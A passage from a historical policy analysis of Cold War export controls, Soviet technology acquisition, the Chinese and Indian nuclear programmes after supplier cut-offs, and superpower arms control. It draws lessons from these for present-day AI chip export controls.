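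The Pentagon's figures, by contrast, show the microelectronics lead halving between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The two findings could both be right, because a country can catch up in making chips while falling behind in computing, which also depends on software, maintenance and trained staff. Even if the gap did narrow during détente, the cause would be unclear, because legal sales, theft and Soviet investment were all substantial in those years.

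Licensing records are also a poor guide to how strict the controls were. Levin and colleagues cite a Senate hearing at which officials reported refusing less than 5 per cent of applications to export to the Soviet Union in 1978, but companies seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused. The Soviet Union also restricted its own trade. Marks (2023) points out in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that Stalin kept the Soviet bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and that this isolation made the embargo easier to enforce. Some of the goods on CoCom's lists would not have reached Soviet factories even if sales had been legal.

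### How Soviet agencies obtained Western technology

Much of what Western governments learned about the Soviet effort came from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, the KGB department that collected scientific and technical secrets. He passed thousands of documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982 under the code name Farewell. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Defense Department relied on the documents to estimate how far the American lead had shrunk.

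The 1985 Pentagon report describes a Soviet system for acquiring Western technology that worked much like a purchasing department. Engineers at weapons design bureaus told their ministries which Western devices or documents they wanted. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled and ranked the requests from 12 ministries and set a budget for individual items. It reserved about half a billion roubles a year for this. It then assigned each request to one or more collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the East European intelligence services.

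The State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce hard currency for legal purchases. When it could not get an item openly, it turned to the intelligence services, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* describes a Technical Center inside the committee that handled both the requests and the material that came back. The ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK reported each year how much research the material had saved them.

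The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Those abroad were known as Line X, and most had scientific training and worked under cover as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. For five of the arms ministries, the GRU probably filled two to ten times as many requests as the KGB.

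One request came from the electronics ministry, which wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, reportedly saving several hundred person-years of work. The figures for the whole VPK programme between 1976 and 1980 are:

| | Total, 1976–80 |
|---|---|
| Requests filled completely | More than 3,500 |
| Pieces of hardware obtained | More than 30,000, of which military projects used about half |
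| Documents obtained | More than 400,000, of which military projects used about a fifth |
| Research costs saved, by Soviet estimates | At least 1.4 billion roubles |

Roughly 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and many came from public databases and conferences. Export controls could have stopped few of these. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as strong evidence that Western controls and security had some effect. It also took the growth of the list of requests, about 15 per cent a year, as a sign of collectors' success, but the list could also have grown because engineers resubmitted unfilled requests.

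The people who produced these figures had reasons to exaggerate. Soviet managers generally inflated savings to look useful. The Pentagon acknowledged this but thought the totals conservative on balance. American officials were campaigning for stricter controls. Los Angeles Times (1985) quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger as saying "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", and reports that his officials refused to say how they had obtained the Soviet estimates. The evidence probably supports no stronger claim than the one in another CIA document, which calls the harm to Western security "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable".

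The totals also depend on how "technology" is defined. A report in a Congressional Research Service (1982) collection includes know-how, materials, manufacturing equipment and finished products, so a conference paper and a complete radar could each count as one acquisition.

The budget of half a billion roubles a year comes to 2.5 billion over five years, nearly twice the savings claimed, though the VPK may not have spent all of it. Soviet leaders cared more about time than money. Officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development. Across the programme, about 27 per cent of the projects that benefited in the early 1980s skipped or shortened a stage of research. The weapons improved, but the Pentagon found that the basic time the Soviet Union took to field advanced weapons had stayed about the same.

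A separate programme sought production equipment in bulk. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services used Western middlemen, who bought controlled goods under false pretences and sent them through third countries. American officials identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries. Over about a decade, the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, from furnaces for processing silicon to machines for testing finished chips. The Pentagon attributed the progress of the Soviet chip industry largely to this equipment.

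Governments did stop some shipments. In late 1983 Sweden and West Germany seized much of a consignment of seven advanced American computers that Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, was sending to the Soviet Union. Mueller had at one time controlled more than 75 companies in six countries.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could cut metal along nine axes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom rules prohibited both sales. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that the exporters described the machines in their paperwork as an older model not subject to export controls, and the Norwegian equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant.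 The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad that made submarine propellers. A propeller blade creates low-pressure areas in the water, where bubbles form and collapse noisily. More accurately made blades delay this, which makes a submarine harder to hear. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. Marks cites one estimate that new American equipment to track the quieter submarines would cost up to $8 billion.

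Sceptics doubted that the machines made so much difference. Western navies had noticed quieter Soviet submarines in the late 1970s, before Toshiba's machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow until his arrest in 1985, had probably alerted the Soviet navy to how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Propellers are also only one source of noise, along with engines and pumps. The Pentagon's 1985 list of acquisitions includes an acoustic analyser that the GRU obtained to help make submarines quieter, so the Soviet navy was also working on the problem in other ways.

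French companies had sold the Soviet Union similar machines before Toshiba did. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned down Soviet approaches until it learned of these sales. The French government later excused the sales by saying the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Toshiba machines may well have produced better propellers, but nobody can say how much of the improvement in Soviet submarines came from them. Lind and Mastanduno say NATO's sensors could not track submarines with the new propellers, which goes beyond the evidence they give.

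Americans were angry mainly at Japan. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers at the Capitol, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. A 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling anything in the United States for three years, and the whole Toshiba group from US government contracts for the same period. Galeev and Sastry describe a ban on all Toshiba imports, but Marks describes a narrower law. Galeev and Sastry attribute the harsh response partly to fears of Japanese technological competition, and note that other diversions which helped Soviet weapons programmes drew no comparable reaction. Allies could reasonably conclude that the punishment depended on who had broken the rules.

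### Theft, copying and the Soviet economy

One reading of this record is that theft made the embargo futile. The Soviet Union got thousands of pieces of chipmaking equipment, Western technology helped some 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, and the American lead in microelectronics shrank by half. The other is that the Soviet Union stayed behind because it relied on copying and could not make good use of what it took.

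The Pentagon traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. Soviet engineers copied one Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept much of its part number. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness, because the West had newer technology by the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a production line.

Both readings can be partly right. A country that only copies lags the leader by at least the time it takes to obtain a sample, reproduce the design and start production. Suppose a legal purchase takes one year, theft takes two, and copying takes five. The lag is then six years without an embargo and seven with one. Theft defeats most of the embargo, but the country stays at least five years behind, however good its spies are. As the Bucy report argued, withholding know-how can do more than withholding samples,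 because it lengthens the copying time.

Copying was also getting harder. The Pentagon expected the overall gap in microelectronics to widen again because reverse-engineering the latest chips required tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering complicated production steps. CIA analyst Douglas Kreshover, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, warned that the general technology gap would probably grow in the 1990s if Soviet industry could not produce and absorb advanced equipment in quantity.

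Soviet factories had little reason to absorb imported technology, because managers had to meet production quotas and installing new equipment could make them fall short. Hanson found that imported chemical plants led to more dependence on imports. At one of them, Soviet managers made the British supplier rewrite its instructions to specify how many times to turn a valve, and in which direction. Factories also struggled to find parts and materials, because firms in different industries had few direct links.

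Government agencies also hindered one another. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all pursuing the same IBM computer, and that agencies often outbid one another. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's description of a "centrally coordinated" effort. The archives are better evidence of what happened inside the Soviet Union, though the VPK may have coordinated the military's requests well while civilian buyers competed for the rest.

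The difference between military and civilian industry may explain much of the disagreement. Soviet arms makers had the best engineers and first call on equipment, so they could put a stolen radar design to use. Civilian industry lacked that ability and passed little back to the military. The embargo therefore probably mattered most for weapons that depended on particular machines, and least for the general backwardness of Soviet computing, which would have persisted without it.

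The Soviet Union made its own chips but still relied on the West for new designs and production equipment. In 1985 the Pentagon saw little prospect of this changing before the end of the century. Soviet production never made CoCom irrelevant, so the Soviet case cannot show whether denial stops working once a rival no longer needs foreign technology.

### Lind and Mastanduno's lessons for China

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that export controls expand over time, which makes them harder to enforce, that they do not keep a determined rival from getting key technologies, and that they cause quarrels among allies.

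CoCom's controls expanded because civilian industry supported the Soviet military, because Washington used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and because politicians did not want to look weak. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Pressure to loosen the controls, meanwhile, weakened enforcement. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. One American sale of precision machines for making ball bearings probably helped the Soviet Union improve its ballistic missile guidance.

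The worst quarrel among the allies concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying the project. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour their Soviet contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse disputes over China, which is a much bigger customer than the Soviet bloc was and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

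Lind and Mastanduno's most important claim is that China absorbs foreign technology far better than the Soviet Union did. Its companies compete at home and abroad and hire engineers from leading foreign firms. China learned to make solar cells and lithium-ion batteries partly from foreigners and now supplies about 80 per cent of the world's exports of each. In chips, SMIC has used older lithography machines to make processors that American officials had hoped it would be unable to produce. Lind and Mastanduno also think controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation, because shortages force companies to make better use of the chips they have.

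The evidence from chips is weaker than that from solar cells. SMIC's older lithography machines came from abroad, so its progress shows skill in using foreign equipment and not yet an ability to replace it. Lind and Mastanduno also cite the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose model rivalled American ones in 2025 despite using fewer and weaker chips. That was an advance in software, so it is little evidence of whether China can master chipmaking. Writing in 2023, Levin and colleagues were less impressed with China's ability to absorb technology. They accepted that it does better than the Soviet Union did, but saw some of the same problems, including weak links between universities and companies. But their figures on those links are from 2016 to 2018 and may be out of date.

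Those who believe CoCom worked offer less evidence than its critics do. Marks says export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War, and observes that Russia after the fall of the Berlin Wall looked more like America in the early 1950s than like the modern West, but central planning would explain that gap just as well. Galeev and Sastry also say CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but most of their article describes how restricted technology got through.

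The more useful disagreement is about what to do next. Marks wants a new CoCom with effective enforcement, and Galeev and Sastry favour stronger multilateral institutions and a registry to track where AI chips go. Lind and Mastanduno would keep the controls narrow and informal, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and some might not join.

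Levin and colleagues reason that restricting technology makes little difference to a country that cannot use it to innovate. If China does absorb technology well, then by the same reasoning it gains more from a lithography machine than the Soviet Union would have, and loses more when suppliers manage to withhold one. China's ability to absorb technology therefore does not simply weaken the case for denial.

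## Weapons programmes after a supplier cut-off in China and India

China and India came much closer to self-sufficiency in nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union did in chipmaking. Each lost its main foreign supplier partway through its programme but still built an arsenal.

### What the Soviet Union gave China

China's leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to argue that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped mainly because he needed Mao Zedong's support in power struggles at home. The early aid was officially peaceful and included a research reactor, uranium prospecting and training. In October 1957, a few months after Mao had backed him against his rivals, Khrushchev promised a sample atomic bomb for teaching, with blueprints, as well as missiles and the equipment to enrich uranium.

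Much of this arrived. While a Soviet team taught at China's main nuclear physics institute between 1957 and 1959, the number of specialists there grew from about 60 to 6,000. But Moscow let its bomb designers lecture only on a 1951 device, and it did not share the technology for making the membranes that an enrichment plant needs.

The alliance soured in 1958, when China shelled a Taiwanese-held island without warning Moscow. The sample bomb sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for months. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the bomb for now, because discovery might wreck its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. A Soviet embassy official later called refusing to send the bomb a "blunder", because the refusal came too late to stop the programme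 and left Moscow without leverage.

### Finishing the Lanzhou plant

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and China had started work on both. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of membranes in turn. The lighter isotope, which a bomb needs, passes through each membrane slightly more easily. A reactor produces plutonium, and a separate chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel.

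When the Soviet experts left, China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was much closer to completion than its plutonium reactor. China's official history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), says the Lanzhou plant was basically complete and had most of its equipment. At the reactor, builders had only dug the foundations and poured the concrete base. China's nuclear ministry therefore stopped work on plutonium and concentrated on Lanzhou.

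The official history is a patriotic book. In one scene, 1,400 people clean the main building overnight, astonishing the Soviet experts, and everyone toasts Mao Zedong Thought. Such a book could be expected to play down Soviet help, which makes its statement that the plant was nearly finished more believable. NSI (2021), an American research company, also describes the building as complete and largely equipped, though it may rely on the same Chinese sources. American intelligence spotted the plant in September 1959 but, according to the Federation of American Scientists, still did not know in early 1963 whether most of the work predated the Soviet withdrawal.

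Lanzhou still lacked several things:

- **Raw material.** The Soviet Union had promised the first supplies of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the plant enriches. Chinese institutes built small, crude production units instead, and had gas of the required quality by December 1960. They called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse", because the proper factory was still under construction.
- **Parts and sound installation.** A survey in 1961 found 1,395 problems. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed over 10,000 leaks, and factories across the country made the missing components.
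- **Membranes.** The plant had its original set but no way to make replacements. Chinese researchers needed about two years to develop their own.
- **Experience.** Soviet instructors had trained 595 key staff, none of whom had ever run a diffusion plant. They tested small machines before large ones, and then recalculated the start-up sequence to get usable uranium half a year sooner than the Soviet plan allowed.

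Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium on 14 January 1964, and China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October. Design work had been under way in Beijing since 1960. On 17 June 1967, after two preparatory tests the previous year, China exploded a full-scale hydrogen bomb, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says it built without foreign help. China took 32 months to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

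### What the withdrawal cost China

The letter of June 1959 allows a rough estimate of the delay. The Soviet leaders wrote that China would need at least two more years to make material for a bomb, so mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou delivered the material about two and a half years after that. The true delay could be longer, since the Soviet leaders were making excuses and had a reason to exaggerate how long China would have to wait anyway. It could also be shorter, because famine and economic collapse after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation drive, would have slowed the work even with the experts present. One to three years is a reasonable range. In July 1959 Chinese planners had allowed eight years for the bomb, but it took just over five.

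The cut-off did more damage to the breadth of the programme than to the first bomb, which needed only one complete production line. Shen and Xia report that only nine of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete in September 1960, and that nine others shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The plutonium reactor did not start until 1966, and China first tested a device containing plutonium at the end of 1968. China also shelved its nuclear submarine, partly because it could not spare the enriched uranium.

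Historians disagree about how much the earlier Soviet help was worth. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. The standard English-language history, *China Builds the Bomb* by John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives more credit to China. According to the Publishers Weekly review of that book, Soviet help was critical at first, but the Chinese did most of the work alone. These judgements are compatible, because China could have done most of the work and still have needed Soviet help to test a bomb in 1964.

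Soviet officials claimed that their aid had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this, and the figure does look too high. It implies that China could not have held its first test before 1979 without the aid. Yet China developed a hydrogen bomb alone in under three years and built a second enrichment plant at Heping, one of the two complexes listed in *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*. Both achievements relied on people and factories that the Soviet Union had helped to create, so they don't show how many years the aid actually saved. China also benefited from foreign training outside the Soviet Union. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Qian Sanqiang, sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, had trained in Paris under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie.

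### India's bomb and its power stations

India had already tested a nuclear device when its suppliers cut it off. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water that let it run on natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but accepted no inspections. It extracted plutonium from the spent fuel and set off a device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, calling the test a peaceful explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976.

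The supplier cut-off did very little to reduce India's ability to make weapons. The CIRUS reactor kept running on Indian fuel until 2010, producing enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. In 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger reactor of its own design, for the same purpose.

The cut-off affected India's nuclear power programme differently. India had planned the programme around a Canadian type of reactor that also needs heavy water. Canada had been helping to build two of these reactors in Rajasthan, and its engineers had finished only the first before the cut-off.

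| Reactor (about 200 MW each) | Who led the work | Construction began | First electricity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 1 | Canada, with India | 1965 | 1972 | 7 |
| Rajasthan 2 | Canada until 1974, then India | 1968 | 1980 | 12 |
| Madras 1 | India | 1971 | 1983 | 12 |
| Madras 2 | India | 1972 | 1985 | 13 |
| Narora 1 | India, to its own revised design | 1976 | 1989 | 13 |

Rajasthan 2 took about five years longer to build than its twin. South Korea, which kept its Canadian supplier, got its first reactor of this type running in five years, between 1977 and 1982. If the cut-off delayed Rajasthan 2 and the two Madras reactors by five years each, India lost about 15 reactor-years of electricity. This is probably an upper estimate, because Indian engineers led the Madras project from the start and might have been slow anyway, whereas South Korea had bought a complete plant from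 Canada.

Much of the delay came from a shortage of heavy water. India had ordered production plants from French and German companies, but they started late and ran badly, and an explosion damaged one of them in 1977. To start Rajasthan 2, India bought heavy water from the Soviet Union, which insisted on inspections in return. In the 1980s the American lawyer Gary Milhollin accused India of secretly getting more through a West German dealer, which India denied. The shortage eventually ended, and by the late 1990s India was exporting heavy water.

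The United States took longer to act than Canada. It had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and had agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched fuel for 30 years. A 1978 American law stopped such exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India called this a breach of contract, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China took over in the 1990s and Russia after that. Tarapur kept running throughout, so the American cut-off mostly changed who supplied the fuel.

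India aimed to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had about 2,700. The cut-off does not explain the whole shortfall, because Indian planners had also missed the targets they set before 1974. The harm from the cut-off was clearest by 2008, when Indian reactors were running at only about half their capacity because the country's own mines could not supply enough uranium.

### Why India waited 24 years

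After 1974 India did not test again until May 1998, when it set off five devices in three days and declared itself a nuclear power. George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) attributes the wait mainly to politics rather than the supplier cut-off, including moral doubts among Indian leaders and the cost of an arsenal to a poor country. Indira Gandhi approved a test in the early 1980s and quickly changed her mind. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for another test, and the government called it off after Washington protested. Threats of economic punishment may have influenced that decision, but a shortage of equipment did not.

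Itty Abraham argues in *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998) that the programme's leaders valued the appearance of self-reliance and presented work as Indian even when it depended on foreign designs and materials. Chinese accounts of the period have a similar bias. Self-reliance became part of the official story in both countries, which probably makes the cut-offs look less effective than they were.

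In both countries, the cut-off limited how much could be produced far more than it hindered the first weapon. China needed one working plant and India needed a few kilograms of plutonium, but India's nuclear power programme needed a steady supply of fuel and heavy water for decades. AI chips are closer to the power programme, because China needs them in quantity. A Chinese chip factory with imported lithography machines resembles the Lanzhou plant in 1960, because it has the equipment but must find its own spare parts and expertise. But it also needs a steady supply of inputs such as memory, and India's experience suggests that such shortages can last ten or twenty years. India's shortages eventually ended, and other sellers filled some of the gaps.

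### What the former suppliers did next

The Soviet Union did not propose mutual limits in response to the Chinese bomb. In 1963, a year before China's first test, it signed a partial test ban with the United States and Britain, which China denounced as an attempt to stop it from becoming a nuclear power. After border fighting in 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified, and joined in 1992. The treaty obliges nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but does not cap their arsenals.

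China did accept some restraints. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which neither it nor the United States has ratified. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit the troops near their shared borders. This agreement limited both the former supplier and the country it had cut off, but it came 33 years after the first Chinese nuclear test and did not cover nuclear weapons.

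No treaty has capped China's nuclear forces. Zhang's *How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make* projected that China could have enough material for thousands more bombs by 2030, while American negotiators were still calling on Beijing to join arms control talks. Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026) calls Chinese nuclear restraint a myth and says the arsenal is expanding rapidly. The publisher's description of Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) raises the possibility of a three-way arms race.

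India's suppliers asked it to limit its weapons programme. After the 1998 tests, American diplomats spent two years pressing India to sign the test ban treaty and stop making material for bombs. India offered only a voluntary pause in testing and tighter controls on its own exports. In 2005 the Bush administration, which wanted India as a partner against China, dropped most of the demands India had not met and promised civilian nuclear trade. That trade required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full inspections, because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

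Since the group needed consensus, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could hold out for stricter terms. They gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group approved the waiver on 6 September 2008. India had agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014, but not the other eight or its weapons reactors. It also repeated its promise not to test, which remained voluntary. The waiver did not limit India's warheads or plutonium production. Critics pointed out that imported uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's own scarce ore for weapons. Outside estimates of the Indian arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. In 2015 Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium for the 1974 test, agreed to sell India uranium again.

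These cases are direct evidence against the claim that self-sufficiency brings mutual limits. China got legal recognition and India got trade, and neither had to accept a ceiling on its weapons. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that both countries were too weak for a bargain between equals. China had a few dozen warheads in the early 1970s, when the superpowers had thousands, and India was never in an arms race with Canada. But that would mean self-sufficiency is not enough and the two sides' relative strength also matters. On current figures for chip output, China is closer to its nuclear position in the early 1970s than to the Soviet Union's parity with the United States.

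### Rivals that agreed, and programmes that stalled

Argentina and Brazil fit the argument for mutual limits better. They were regional rivals, the United States restricted its nuclear exports to both in the late 1970s, and both then developed their own enrichment technology in secret. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Their presidents toured each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's sites. However, neither had built a weapon, both had recently returned to civilian rule, and the United States was not a party to the deal. Self-sufficiency may have given each country something worth inspecting, but improved political relations seem to explain the agreement better.

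Since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January under an agreement not to attack those sites, but they have not agreed to any limits on weapons.

China and India are also unusual among countries that suppliers refused, because both had large populations, capable scientists and governments willing to spend for decades. Choosing them as cases because they succeeded makes denial look less effective than it is. American pressure ended the sale of a French plutonium-extraction plant to South Korea in 1976, and South Korea gave up its weapons programme. In 1988, under similar pressure, Taiwan shut down the reactor best suited to making plutonium. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so neither could ignore the threat that came with the refusal. Libya had no such protector, but it lacked engineers. It bought centrifuges and thousands of parts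 on the black market but never enriched a useful amount of uranium. It abandoned the effort in December 2003, two months after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment of components. China does not depend on the United States for its defence, and its chip industry has little in common with Libya's centrifuge programme.

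## Export denial and arms control between the superpowers, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies never moved from export denial to arms control with the Soviet Union. They kept CoCom's embargo in place through three decades of arms control, and they tightened or loosened it mostly for reasons other than arms control. The Soviet case is still the main precedent for such a move because the Soviet Union accepted limits on its nuclear forces, while neither China nor India had to cap its arsenal after a supplier cut it off.

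### The combined timeline

The counts of embargoed items and approved exceptions below come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

| Year | Export controls | Arms control and related events |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Western governments found CoCom in November, with 86 items on its list | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August |
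| 1952 | The list peaks at 285 items during the Korean War | None |
| 1954 | Members cut the list from 265 items to 170 | None |
| 1958 | Members cut the list from 181 items to 118 | The nuclear powers pause testing, until 1961 |
| 1963 | The list is growing again, and reaches 161 items by 1965 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1972 | The list has 151 items; the value of approved exceptions rises from $56 million to $124 million in a year | SALT I agreements |
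| 1979 | CoCom reviews its list, after approving 1,035 exceptions the year before | SALT II |
| 1980 | The United States starts blocking nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union | President Jimmy Carter asks the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II |
| 1983–85 | The United States, and then CoCom, relax controls on China | Soviet negotiators walk out of nuclear arms talks and later return |
| 1987 | The Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal breaks | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
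| 1990–91 | Members drop much of the industrial list | START I |
| 1994 | CoCom ends in March | START I takes effect in December |

Item counts are only a rough measure of strictness, because one item could cover a single alloy or a whole class of computers. Still, the reductions of 1954 and 1958 each removed more than a third of the list, and no treaty followed for five years. The fighting in Korea had stopped, and European governments wanted to trade. Washington also had less to threaten them with. In 1949 its aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more.

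The INF Treaty is the clearest case of overlap between export denial and arms control. The superpowers signed it in December 1987, the year of the Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal. Separate American restrictions on Soviet tariffs and credits also stayed in place. At a May 1988 hearing, printed in CSCE's *Soviet Trade Reform* (1988), a commission member read out a letter to the commerce secretary, which noted that official policy was still to support those restrictions.

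### Why the two policies could coexist

CoCom limited inputs, while the treaties limited deployed weapons. Soviet missiles were subject to both. SALT I capped the number of launchers, and CoCom restricted the machine tools and electronics that could make the missiles more accurate. The treaties did not oblige the United States to sell the Soviet Union anything, and the United States could count Soviet silos by satellite without trade records. American negotiators could therefore sign an agreement without changing the embargo.

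The separation would be harder to maintain with AI chips, because Washington restricts their export and a ceiling on compute would also cover them. Suppose Northland and Southland agreed that Southland could add 5 million H100e a year. Southland can make only 1 million, so if Northland still refused to sell it chips, Southland would gain nothing from the ceiling. It would presumably demand access to chips or chipmaking tools in return for signing. A limit on the largest training runs would be closer to the Soviet pattern, because it would restrict how each side used its chips and leave their supply to other rules.

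### What brought the superpowers to arms control

The United States tried to keep the design of the atomic bomb secret, even from its British allies, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with the help of spies. The superpowers agreed to ban some nuclear tests only in 1963 and to limit their nuclear forces only in 1972. The failure of denial was necessary for arms control, since a country without nuclear weapons has none to limit, but something else must explain why the agreements came when they did.

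The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the agreements of 1963 much better. Within ten months of nearly going to war, the two governments had set up a direct communications line and signed the test ban with Britain. Even then they could not agree on inspections. American negotiators wanted at least seven a year to check for underground tests, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three, and the treaty did not ban underground testing.

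The superpowers could agree to limit their forces only once those forces were roughly equal. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had matched the United States in land-based missiles and was still building more. By then, the United States could also verify a limit on launchers using satellites, which had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960.

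Both governments also had a financial reason to negotiate. A missile defence is expensive, and the other side can often overwhelm it more cheaply by adding warheads. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system, so the Nixon administration had reason to use the system as a bargaining chip while it still could. The INF Treaty had different causes. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the arms race, became the Soviet leader in 1985.

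None of these causes depended on whether CoCom was working. When American officials learned in the early 1980s how much technology Soviet agencies had obtained, they campaigned for stricter enforcement rather than proposing mutual limits on chipmaking equipment or machine tools.

### Kissinger's linkage and the first trade licences

In the 1970s the two governments tried to reduce tension, a policy known as détente. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, hoped to use things Moscow wanted, including trade and arms talks, to get Soviet restraint elsewhere. He called this linkage. At a February 1969 press briefing, recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he recalled the 1950s view that a political settlement had to come before an arms settlement.

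Staff talking points for Nixon, attached to a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that month, argued that political conditions, rather than the arms race itself, had caused almost all crises. The administration wanted progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to SALT. The talks opened that November, although the Vietnam War continued for years.

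Supporters of linkage disagreed about how to use trade. Some expected it to tie the Soviet economy to the West, giving Moscow more to lose from a confrontation. Others thought this would only strengthen an adversary, and wanted a specific concession in return for each important sale. The Soviet government officially held that trade could not buy political concessions.

The first test was a sale of 311 gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle plants. CoCom did not restrict the machines, but American law did. According to GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), an investigation by Congress's auditors, Nixon refused the licences three times. Officials discussed asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The Soviet Union publicly rejected attempts to link trade to political concessions.

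Nixon approved the machines in May 1971, but GAO could not find his reasons in the files. SALT may have been one of them. *Nixon and Arms Control*, an edition of his secret White House recordings, counts about 100 conversations that discussed SALT substantively between mid-February and the end of May, and he announced a breakthrough in the talks that May. The timing suggests a link, but there is no record of an exchange.

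### The Bryant grinders and missile accuracy

Critics most often attacked the sale of machines that the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made for grinding miniature ball bearings. The Kennedy administration had stopped a similar sale in 1961 because precision bearings have military uses, including in missile guidance. In 1972 an interagency committee unanimously recommended another refusal. The White House never adopted the recommendation, which it received just before the Moscow summit where Nixon signed the SALT I agreements.

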